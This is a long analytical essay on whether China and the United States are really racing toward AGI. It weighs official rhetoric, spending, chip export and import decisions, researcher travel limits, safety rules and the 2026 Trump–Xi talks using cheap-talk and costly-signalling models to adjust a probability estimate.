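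Copying is easier in AI, as DeepSeek's quick reproduction of OpenAI's reasoning models suggests, but it helps most when the leader's version works. Soviet spies obtained good information about the American atomic bomb, and the first Soviet one was a copy. They also obtained early American ideas for the hydrogen bomb, but those ideas were wrong, and Soviet physicists worked on that design in vain until 1954, according to Holloway. AI followers are closer to the Soviet position with the atomic bomb, because they can see that a released model works.

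False alarms may also last longer with AI. Satellites could count missile launchers, which ended the missile gap, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that AI advances are relatively easy to fake. A government that wanted to exaggerate its strength, as Khrushchev did, would find it easier with AI than with missiles.

The last difference is that the winner may lose control of what it has built. Leaders who took this danger seriously would have a reason to hold back that most earlier racers lacked, so the historical rates would be too high for AI. Biological weapons are the closest precedent, because they can escape and kill the people who make them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet Union blamed tainted meat and continued its programme.

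## Reading stated motives and official rhetoric

The historical record supports a starting probability of somewhere between 20% and 60% that a feared rival is really racing. The easiest evidence to add is what the rival's leaders say about their aims. Washington and Beijing both publish a great deal about AI. Most of it should hardly change the estimate, but economists and political scientists have worked out how to identify the parts that should change it.

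### When words carry information

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a statement can be informative even if the speaker gives up nothing to make it, as long as the speaker and the listener want similar things. A pilot who tells the control tower how much fuel is left has no reason to lie, because both want the plane to land safely. But a government that tells its rival how badly it wants AGI may have a reason to mislead, because their interests can conflict.

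A simple version of their model shows how quickly the information disappears. Suppose Beijing's commitment to AGI is a number between 0 and 1. Beijing knows the number, and Washington considers every value equally likely. Washington wants its response, such as export controls, to match the true number, but Beijing wants the response to be lower by *b*. Beijing can say either "we are hardly interested" or "we are serious".

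Suppose Beijing says "hardly interested" whenever its commitment is below a cutoff *x*. Washington will then respond with the average of the values below the cutoff, *x*/2. If Beijing says "serious", Washington will respond with the average of the values above it, (1 + *x*)/2. At the cutoff itself Beijing must not care which it says, so the response it would like, *x* − *b*, has to be halfway between the two:

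*x* − *b* = (1 + 2*x*)/4, which gives *x* = 1/2 + 2*b*

If *b* is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.7, so "hardly interested" could mean anything from 0 to 0.7, while "serious" means somewhere between 0.7 and 1. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the cutoff is 1, and Beijing denies any interest whatever the truth is.

A statement that serves the speaker's interests is weak evidence, while an admission that goes against them can be strong evidence. An AI company founder who is raising money has the opposite bias to Beijing's, because bold aims attract investors. A founder's statement that "AGI is a long way off" is therefore stronger evidence than "our goal is AGI."

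A public statement can also make it harder for a leader to change course later. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders who commit themselves in public and then back down face "audience costs", meaning punishment by voters or colleagues. He expected democracies to generate these costs more easily than autocracies. Jessica Weeks replied in 2008 that party elites can punish the leaders of many autocracies too. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders seldom commit themselves so clearly, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. An audience can punish a broken promise only if it can tell that the leader has broken it. A numerical target for 2030 therefore creates some audience costs, but a promise to "win the AI race" creates almost none because it has no deadline or measure of success.

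The intended audience also matters. Governments tell foreigners whatever might reassure or impress them. Companies tell investors about huge markets, and although many countries punish lies about revenue, nobody goes to prison for stating AGI as a goal. Instructions to a government's own officials are the most informative because they are hard to fake. If leaders tell provincial governors to pursue something the leaders don't want, the governors will waste money on it, and leaders are unlikely to get what they do want without telling the governors, unless a secret programme can do the work.

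### Five questions about a statement

An estimator can put the same questions to every statement, whichever country it comes from:

1. Who is speaking?
2. Does the speaker have the authority to make it happen?
3. Who is the intended audience?
4. What does the speaker gain if the audience believes it?
5. Would a government with the opposite intention say the same thing?

The last question matters most because it is the likelihood ratio in plain words. In a July 2026 speech to an international AI conference in Shanghai, for example, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, urged that AI always remain under human control, and asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Nobody in China has more authority, but the audience was foreign, and China would gain if other countries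 came to see American chip controls as an abuse of national security. A Chinese government that was secretly racing to AGI would also have strong reasons to give this speech, so the speech should barely change the estimate.

American remarks can be just as poor a guide to motive. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", a line Ryan Hass played at the start of Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. A government planning a sprint to superintelligence could say this, but so could one that only wanted to build more power stations.

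### Ranking Chinese sources

The Communist Party's system for passing instructions down to officials is partly public, which helps readers of Chinese policy. The table ranks the main sources by how much they bind the state.

| Source | Reason for its weight | What it has contained on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo meetings and study sessions | The top leaders set the direction for everyone below them, but the published summaries are short and vague. | One mention in 2023 |
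| Five-year plans | Officials at every level write their own plans to match. | One clause in 2026 |
| State Council plans | These instruct ministries and provinces, often with targets and dates. | An ambiguous phrase in 2017 and adoption targets in 2025 |
| Ministries and local governments | They reveal how officials understood the leadership, but they also attach fashionable labels to win funding. | Many programmes since 2020 |
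| State media | Chinese-language articles often explain policy to officials. English-language ones are mostly for foreigners. | An explanation of the term in 2023 and a warning about its dangers in 2026 |
| Scholars and advisers | Some have briefed the leadership, but it is hard to tell whether they are reporting its views or lobbying it. | Talk of a move from "weak" to "strong" AI |
| Company founders | They know their own companies' plans, but they do not speak for the state. | Open ambition to build AGI |

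The clearest statements come from sources at the bottom of the table, such as founders and city governments, and the vaguest come from the Politburo at the top. Two people can therefore build opposite cases from accurate quotations by choosing different sources. Sources also copy each other, so an estimator should count a Politburo sentence repeated by a ministry, a province and a newspaper as one piece of evidence.

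### The Chinese texts from 2017 to 2026

Claims that China wants AGI usually start from the State Council's plan of July 2017. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* quotes a line from it about "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The Chinese is more ambiguous than this translation, because the word for "general" could modify either "artificial intelligence" or "mathematical models". In the second case, the planners wanted general-purpose mathematics for AI. One of the plan's targets for 2030 was a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan, and a government might set the same kind of target for another industry, such as electric cars.

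In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever in global technological competition, and urged scientists to enter uncharted territory. The Jamestown Foundation treats the speech as a blueprint that presupposed AGI, "even if the term itself was not used". This reads a lot into the speech, since leaders say similar things about quantum computing.

In spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the development of "通用人工智能", usually translated as AGI. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, this was the first time China's top leaders had used the term. In early 2025, the newsletter presented the dispute as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic".

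Xi returned to AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. Jamestown translates his key phrase, 占领先机、赢得优势, as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and sees in the session a "tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon". Nothing in the Chinese phrase means "decisive", a word that may well alarm readers who know the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. A plainer translation would be "seize the early opportunity and win an advantage", and elsewhere Jamestown translates the same words as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". Xi was clearly talking about competition with other countries, but the phrase doesn't imply a point at which one country wins for good.

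The AI Plus initiative became a full State Council plan in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Its numerical targets are for intelligent devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Jamestown argues that the plan's emphasis on AI agents and foundation models made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. The targets suggest a more ordinary aim, since a governor can meet them without anyone in the province trying to build AGI.

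The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, has the most important wording so far. After listing technologies to encourage, including AI agents and robots, it adds a clause on exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* calls this the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since the Politburo mentioned it in 2023. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

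China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, uses the weak verb "explore" for AGI but calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve technological self-reliance. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that Beijing is not yet convinced that building ever larger models is the only way to more general AI, or does not want to base national strategy on a disputed concept. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, points out in the DigiChina collection that the government's 2026 work report, which sets out the year's tasks, does not mention AGI.

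Beijing's city government had already used the verb "explore" in a May 2023 policy. Jamestown quotes the policy, which promised to explore "new paths" to 通用人工智能 in almost the same words and paired this with uses in medicine, finance, government and self-driving cars. National planners seem to have borrowed the city's three-year-old wording, which makes the clause look less like a sudden decision to race.

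### Why the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", because 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence" and 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose". In English, the first term suggests a mind as capable as a human's, while the second might only mean a model that can both translate letters and write code.

Context sometimes settles what an official term means. A few months after the Politburo used the term in 2023, an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, referred to the meeting and explained the difference between "specialised" and "general-purpose" AI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic argues that the article was describing systems that can do several tasks and did not suggest that they would outthink people. Official newspapers often clarify new slogans like this, so the article is better evidence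 of what the leaders meant than a dictionary definition.

At other times the term clearly has the stronger meaning. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city set up in 2020 with support from two national ministries, uses it in its name, and its task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human. The Believer also has a good point about 2023. So many people were talking about human-level AI that spring that someone in the room almost certainly thought of it when China's leaders used the term.

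Chinese writers can avoid the ambiguity. Eddie Wu of Alibaba used the Latin letters "AGI" when he called it a certainty, and "ASI", for artificial superintelligence, when he named the ultimate goal. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 of a transition from weak to "strong AI", another term for human-level systems. The five-year plan uses the looser term, perhaps to mean general-purpose AI, or perhaps because people with different expectations could all accept it.

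Translation problems affect warnings too. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that during a 智能爆发, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The phrase can mean "intelligence explosion", the rapid self-improvement that Aschenbrenner predicted, but some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not call for a slowdown, and it may have been giving only its own view.

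### The dispute over whether China seeks AGI

One group of analysts reads these texts as a programme to spread AI through the economy. Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi expects AI to improve a huge number of industries, and that Chinese leaders, unlike Americans, do not interpret each new development as a step towards AGI. But he also considers AI the technology that Beijing cares about most by far. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the idea of an escalating race to AGI misleading and argues that American companies are the ones racing. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also finds that the new five-year plan emphasises adoption. ChinaTalk presented the arguments of two characters and judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case.

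The other group sees AGI as a settled aim. Jamestown argues that Beijing treats adoption and frontier research as two parts of one strategy. Adoption earns money and political support, and frontier research gives China a form of general intelligence that foreigners cannot cut off. A CSET study reviewed papers that Chinese scientists published in Chinese and English from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI, and CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards it were genuine. The Believer cites two founders: Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, who said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, who called AGI the only meaningful thing to work on for the next ten years.

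Several facts are hard to reconcile with the view that China is pursuing only an adoption programme. Ministries were supporting an institute for human-like general intelligence in 2020, when AGI was still an eccentric topic. The planners added a clause on AGI in 2026, when they could easily have left it out. *Qiushi* would have little reason to warn Party officials about AI threatening human survival if they saw AI only as a tool for factories. Chinese companies have also become more ambitious since ChinaTalk's debate. In May 2026 Liang told investors at a closed meeting that he was devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. Liang had a reason to sound ambitious to investors, but his remarks were not aimed at Washington. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese companies were keener on AGI and self-improving AI than most people believed, and described his own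 view as an outlier.

Those who see AGI as a settled aim have a harder time explaining the official record. If AGI had been a top priority since 2017, it is odd that the leadership hardly ever named it in instructions to the officials who would have to deliver it, and that the industry ministry, when it did fund AGI, listed it alongside the metaverse. Jamestown explains the silence by counting adoption as a pillar of the AGI strategy, which makes AI Plus evidence for the strategy too. But then almost any AI policy would confirm the theory, and estimators can't learn anything from a policy that would be expected whether or not the theory were true.

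CSET's method avoids the problem of insincere speeches, since scientists do not spend years on papers to mislead foreign analysts. But it measures researchers' interests. A similar search of American papers would find at least as much work on the foundations of AGI, and nobody would conclude from it that the US government had an AGI programme. The papers CSET studied all date from before or around the release of ChatGPT.

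The two groups' views are closer than their headlines suggest. Jamestown writes that China's pursuit of AGI is no "quixotic moonshot" and describes a broad, patient effort in which Beijing seeks AGI alongside other aims. Someone could accept this whole account and still give a state-directed sprint a low probability, because a sprint would sacrifice those other aims.

Chinese researchers may mean something different by AGI than Americans do. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that they tend to imagine AGI developing slowly through robots and contact with the physical world, whereas Americans imagine a sudden explosion in software. A government that expects this slower path could sincerely want AGI and still see little point in reaching it six months before anyone else.

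### The evidence behind the Commission's claim

When the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". A reader would expect the Commission's 793-page annual report to give the evidence for this claim.

The commissioners' report does not support the claim that China is racing towards AGI. It mentions AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending an American programme, and none of these passages gives evidence of a Chinese one. Its summaries of Chinese policy describe a government that wants an AI industry strong enough to survive American restrictions. The report's definition of AGI makes the claim harder to check. It covers systems "as good as or better than" people but also requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so it is unclear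 which standard China was supposed to be racing to meet.

Critics also found basic mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a model. These are embarrassing in a report that recommends a vast AI project, but they are not evidence about Beijing's intentions, which people who know very little about AI can still judge correctly.

Congress created the Commission to look for threats from China, so its members had every reason to publish good evidence for Helberg's claim if they had it. A secret decision might have left no trace in public documents, or the commissioners might have had intelligence they could not publish. Still, the claim itself should not raise anyone's estimate, and the lack of support for it should lower the estimate slightly. This applies only to 2024, before DeepSeek's success and the new five-year plan.

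### American "dominance" and its Chinese readers

American texts need the same scrutiny. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan aims at "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This official document directs federal agencies, so it has real authority. But its main audience was American, and the administration stood to gain from the language, because fear of losing helps justify removing regulations and building data centres. A government would write this whether it expected superintelligence in two years or wanted to sell more chips. The phrase is therefore good evidence that Washington wants to be ahead, which was already clear, but poor evidence of a sprint to superintelligence.

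Chorzempa finds the Chinese plan strikingly similar in tone, with military metaphors about storming "heavily fortified positions" and a call to win the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. The Party has long used the language of battle for its campaigns, including the one against rural poverty, so Chinese readers would find the plan's wording more familiar than Americans, who could easily mistake it for a declaration of a race. Anyone who discounts the Chinese metaphors as habit should also discount the word "dominance".

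Some American statements are more specific. Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that if China reached superintelligence first, it could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and subjugate the country permanently. This is close to the full race framing, and an official who cared only about exports would have less reason to say it. Chinese official texts contain nothing so explicit about an American victory. But White House advisers had dismissed imminent AGI the year before, so Bessent's warning is stronger evidence of his own beliefs than of a national plan.

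On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The lack of a definition suggests that the order was not a directive to pursue superintelligence. Three days earlier, the two governments had given different accounts of a summit between Trump and Xi. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Estimators who read only one side's account of a meeting will sometimes be wrong about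 what the other side accepted.

Chinese commentators do not seem to have taken the new name as the start of a race to superintelligence. The scholar Jiang Yuhao, writing in a Chinese policy journal, treated it as a change of label that would not fix AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry. Jiang was writing for Chinese readers, so the article is better evidence of what informed people in China think than state media's English-language output.

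A more common Chinese explanation for American talk of an AI race is that somebody profits from it. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retold a *Wired* investigation into Build American AI, a group linked to technology investors that paid for messages stoking fear of China. State media had an obvious motive to publicise the story, but the original reporting was American. An essay in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* argues that right-wing Silicon Valley investors promote rivalry with China to protect their own interests. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for the newsletter, found the essay's comparisons crude and warned that Chinese thinkers misread American technology strategy too.

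Some Chinese engineers do feel they are in a race, but with other companies. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a personal blog post that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race", because other companies would develop their models even if he slacked off. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes him as especially unwilling to see Anthropic control the most advanced AI. Liu had nothing obvious to gain from saying so, and he worried that censors would remove part of the post. His fear of an American victory is called enmity in the race models, but one engineer's feelings are weak evidence of how the Politburo feels.

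### One chip, four interpretations

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, tested how much official talk depends on who is talking. They compared what the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries wrote about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1, a model trained on Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had made these chips less powerful so it could sell them in China under American export rules.

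American officials took the chips as proof that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Xinhua said on its website that the chips proved the controls had failed and had only pushed Chinese companies to innovate. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, engineers cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software. American users of Reddit mostly discussed Nvidia's share price, after the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

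The two governments agreed about the facts but drew opposite conclusions, and each government's conclusion supported a policy it already had. The cheap-talk model predicts this of speakers with strong interests. The Zhihu engineers were more informative because they admitted a weakness in a product they admired. In other cases, an estimator can likewise look for what specialists tell each other in their own language, particularly if it contradicts their own side's account.

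Liu and Widder argue that commentary about an AI race does not describe an existing race. Their comparison shows that official language is a bad guide to whether there is a race, but it doesn't rule one out. Their four labels also summarise only the dominant view in each set of texts, and people who discuss AI chips on Reddit and Zhihu are not typical of either country's public.

### How far rhetoric should move the estimate

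The texts should lower the starting probability of a Chinese state-directed sprint, but only a little. The best evidence is what the leadership has told its own officials. It has given them dates and percentages for adoption but only a single clause about exploring AGI, and the annual list of tasks omitted AGI altogether. This is more likely if there is no sprint than if there is one. But governments can hide even very large programmes, as the Soviet Union did with its Moon programme, so the silence can't count for much. The AGI clause and the *Qiushi* warning are also weak evidence for a sprint. A reasonable adjustment would lower the central figure from 37.5% to about 30%. Cutting it to 5% on the basis of Chinese speeches, or raising it to 80% on the basis of quotes from Liang Wenfeng, would put too much trust in public statements.

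Founders' statements should instead inform estimates of how likely it is that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. They should raise that probability noticeably, because several leading developers have stated the aim for years and Liang repeated it in private.

A Chinese analyst estimating the chance of an American sprint should raise the estimate slightly, mainly because officials like Bessent describe superintelligence as decisive. The words "dominance" and "super intelligence" should add almost nothing to the estimate.

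New wording could justify a much bigger change. If a future Chinese work report named AGI in its strong sense and gave officials a date for it, provincial governors would have to act on it, and the leadership could not easily claim to have meant better chatbots. Beijing would be right to react the same way to an American order that defined superintelligence and directed an agency to build it.

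## Checking statements against costly actions

Official statements lowered the estimated probability of a Chinese sprint only from 37.5% to about 30%. What governments buy, sell, build and forbid can change the estimate more, provided the action requires a sacrifice they would make only if they meant what they said.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can tie their own hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for example by signing a treaty with inspections. Or they can sink costs by using up resources at the start that they cannot recover, for example by moving an army to a border. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although a crisis is then more likely to end in war because backing down is harder.

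*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied these ideas to AI and used two further categories. Instalment costs fall due year after year, like the cost of hosting inspectors. Reducible costs are payments that the payer can partly recover later. Much AI spending is reducible. A company that loses interest in AGI can rent out its data centre, so building one for $10 billion commits the company to much less than that amount.

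Suppose a government gains *B* when its rival trusts it, and a signal costs a sincere government *c*₁ and an insincere one *c*₂. The signal separates the two when

*c*₁ < *B* < *c*₂

Suppose, using invented figures, that being trusted is worth 5 to a government. By letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, an honest government might lose 2 in commercial secrets and a cheating one might lose 10, so only the honest government would let them in. Either government might lose 0.1 by installing a telephone hotline, so both would install one, and observers couldn't tell from this which was honest.

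Even a costly action can be misleading evidence of what a government believes. It may serve another purpose, as when a government turns away foreign chips to protect its own chipmakers. The action that matters may be secret, as the Soviet decision to go to the Moon was. The cost may fall on someone other than the people who made the decision, as when the US government blocks a chip sale and Nvidia loses the revenue. And a government may have had no choice, as when it doesn't buy chips because none are for sale to it.

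### What a sprint and a strategy of adoption predict

The main alternative to a state-directed sprint is an adoption strategy, in which a government tries to spread AI through its own economy and sell it abroad. The two strategies should look different in at least seven ways.

| Indicator | In a state-directed sprint | In a strategy of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The state pools the best chips in one or two projects. | Many companies and regions have chips. |
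| Spending | The state pays for training runs that no company could justify. | Companies invest because they expect customers. |
| Chip trade | The state gets every advanced chip it can and sells none to its rival. | The state gives up some speed for export revenue or a domestic chip industry. |
| Researchers | Leading researchers need permission to travel and publish. | They travel, publish and change jobs. |
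| Model release | The best models stay secret. | The best models go to customers, sometimes free. |
| Safety rules | The state waives rules that cause delay. | The state keeps rules that make people trust the products. |
| Armed forces | Officers help to direct the leading developers. | The forces buy commercial models for particular tasks. |

### Who controls the computing power

Beijing has more influence over computing power than Washington does, but has mostly used it to spread chips across the country. A national programme launched in 2022 steers data centres towards eight regional hubs, many of them in the poorer west. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that centres less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. Chinese chips were slower and harder to program, so the order delayed AI development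 for the sake of self-reliance, a trade-off that a government in a desperate hurry would be unlikely to make.

The American government has not pooled private chips either. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. But the programme connects government laboratories' supercomputers and data for scientific research, and the leading AI companies kept their own chips, staff and plans.

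### What the two countries spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the four largest American cloud companies, announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. That is about 2% of American economic output, compared with peaks of about 0.4% each for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Brookings also cites a projection of more than $2.8 trillion in American spending on AI computing by 2029.

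American companies are already spending more, relative to the economy, than a historical state sprint did, without the state being in charge. This spending is strong evidence that their managers expect very large returns, but it does not show whether they expect them from AGI or from renting out computers. It is poor evidence about the government's aims, because the government is not paying.

Chinese companies plan to spend far less. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and later said it would spend more. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. If Alibaba spends its original sum evenly, the two companies' plans come to about $41 billion a year, a sixteenth of the American figure. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it covers two Chinese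 companies and four American ones. Bank of America estimated all Chinese AI investment in 2025, including the state's, at 600 to 700 billion yuan, or up to $98 billion.

More than half of that came from the government, so the Chinese state's share is much closer than the American state's to what we would expect in a sprint. But a good deal of public money went to local data centres, and Chinese media reported in 2025 that many of them were largely idle. It is more likely that local officials built the idle centres to look modern than that they were part of a secret AGI project.

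### Why low Chinese spending is weak evidence

Chinese companies cannot buy all the chips they want. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem had never been money but the American ban on advanced chips. In November 2025 Tencent said it would invest less that year than planned, and its executives blamed the supply of chips. Brookings expects Chinese developers to lag in computing power for the foreseeable future unless export controls or China's own chip industry change a great deal.

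The chip shortage makes low spending much weaker evidence against a sprint. Suppose that chips were plentiful, and that low spending had a 10% probability under a sprint and an 80% probability under a strategy of adoption. Observing low spending would then cut an estimator's probability of a sprint from 30% to about 5%. When chips are scarce, low spending is likely under either strategy. If the probabilities are 70% and 90%, observing it cuts the estimate from 30% to only 25%.

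How a country divides its scarce chips is better evidence of its priorities than how many it has. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research on the next generation. A state sprinting to build advanced AI would have put research first, even if that meant cutting off customers. This is one company's experience, but the chip shortage doesn't explain why customers came before research.

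### Chips that Beijing did not buy

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, but it was far better than anything the company could legally sell there before. Supporters argued that the sale would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, an aim that fits a contest for market share better than a race to build advanced AI first.

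Beijing limited imports of H200 chips, and few orders followed. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" while they tried to build their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy, so he had a motive to make the sales look harmless, but his remark is consistent with Beijing's import limits.

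This is the best single piece of evidence against a Chinese sprint, because the policy hurt China's own developers, but it isn't conclusive. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about possible hidden controls in an earlier chip, and a government that feared sabotage might refuse foreign chips even if it badly wanted AGI. A government that expected AGI in ten years could also decide that a domestic chip industry was the quickest route to it.

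Smuggling points in the other direction, at least for companies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Some buyers in China evidently wanted these chips enough to break the law. But the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs officers had begun a crackdown on Nvidia chips, including smuggled ones, whereas a state that was racing would have let them in.

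### Researchers and published models

The clearest sign of secrecy in China is the limits on foreign travel by people who work in AI. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, and other outlets reported that some DeepSeek employees had given up their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that two founders of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, could not leave China while officials reviewed its sale to Meta.

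A government sprinting to develop AI would restrict its AI researchers' travel to protect its secrets. But it might also do so to stop foreigners from buying promising companies, or because it feared arrests like that of a senior Huawei executive, whom Canada detained in 2018 at the request of the United States. Chinese researchers have also kept publishing. In September 2025 DeepSeek described in *Nature* how it had trained R1, which would be odd for the authorities to allow if they regarded the method as a state secret. The United States has kept out some Chinese graduate students with military links since 2020, but it does not stop its own AI researchers from travelling.

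China's free models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Brookings notes that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's models. A developer that gives a model away loses some sales and lets every competitor study it, so it sacrifices any technical lead it has. A company that is behind has less to lose, however, and may stop giving its models away when it catches up. The best American models are mostly closed, but their owners sell access to them, so the profit motive is enough to explain why they are closed.

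### Safety rules

Since August 2023, binding national rules in China have governed content and data for companies that offer generative AI to the public, and many of these companies must first pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules burden Chinese companies by delaying products. But they exempt research that is not offered to the public, and the assessments deal mainly with content, including political content, so a secret AGI project would not have to break them. The rules are therefore only weak evidence against a Chinese sprint to AGI.

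In the United States, on his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI, which had required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. Since January 2026, a California law has nevertheless required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. We would expect a government sprinting to develop AI to remove federal rules, but technology companies also lobbied for their removal, and the administration gave up very little by removing them.

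### The armed forces

The Chinese and US militaries are both buying AI quickly. CSET researchers counted more than 2,800 AI contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Militaries buy useful technology under either hypothesis, so these purchases are weak evidence for choosing between them.

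The Pentagon's attitude to safety is more relevant. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. This is very close to the trade-off that defines a sprint, although the strategy concerned the military's use of AI, not the training of frontier models. A month later the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and threatened to force it to do so under a 1950 law. Anthropic refused, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

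The threat showed how quickly Washington could try to take control of a developer. The outcome is poor evidence of a sprint to AGI, because a government that believed AGI would decide everything would be unlikely to stop working with one of the few companies that might build it.

### The diplomacy of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, and that licensed American chips were still not reaching China in mid-September.

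Chinese and US officials made more progress before Xi's visit to Washington, which began on 23 September, by discussing AI during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this a first dialogue on AI. It was the first under the trade arrangement, but the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024.

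The summit produced two parallel texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whose next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese list, published as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". Both texts include an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither limits what anyone may build. AI is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list.

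Foreign Minister Wang Yi went a little further than either text and said that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had turned down such cooperation and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. A government can refuse to share safety research with a rival and still want a phone call when the rival's AI goes wrong, so the two accounts conflict less than they appear to. China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that it was willing to continue the dialogue but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges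 with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

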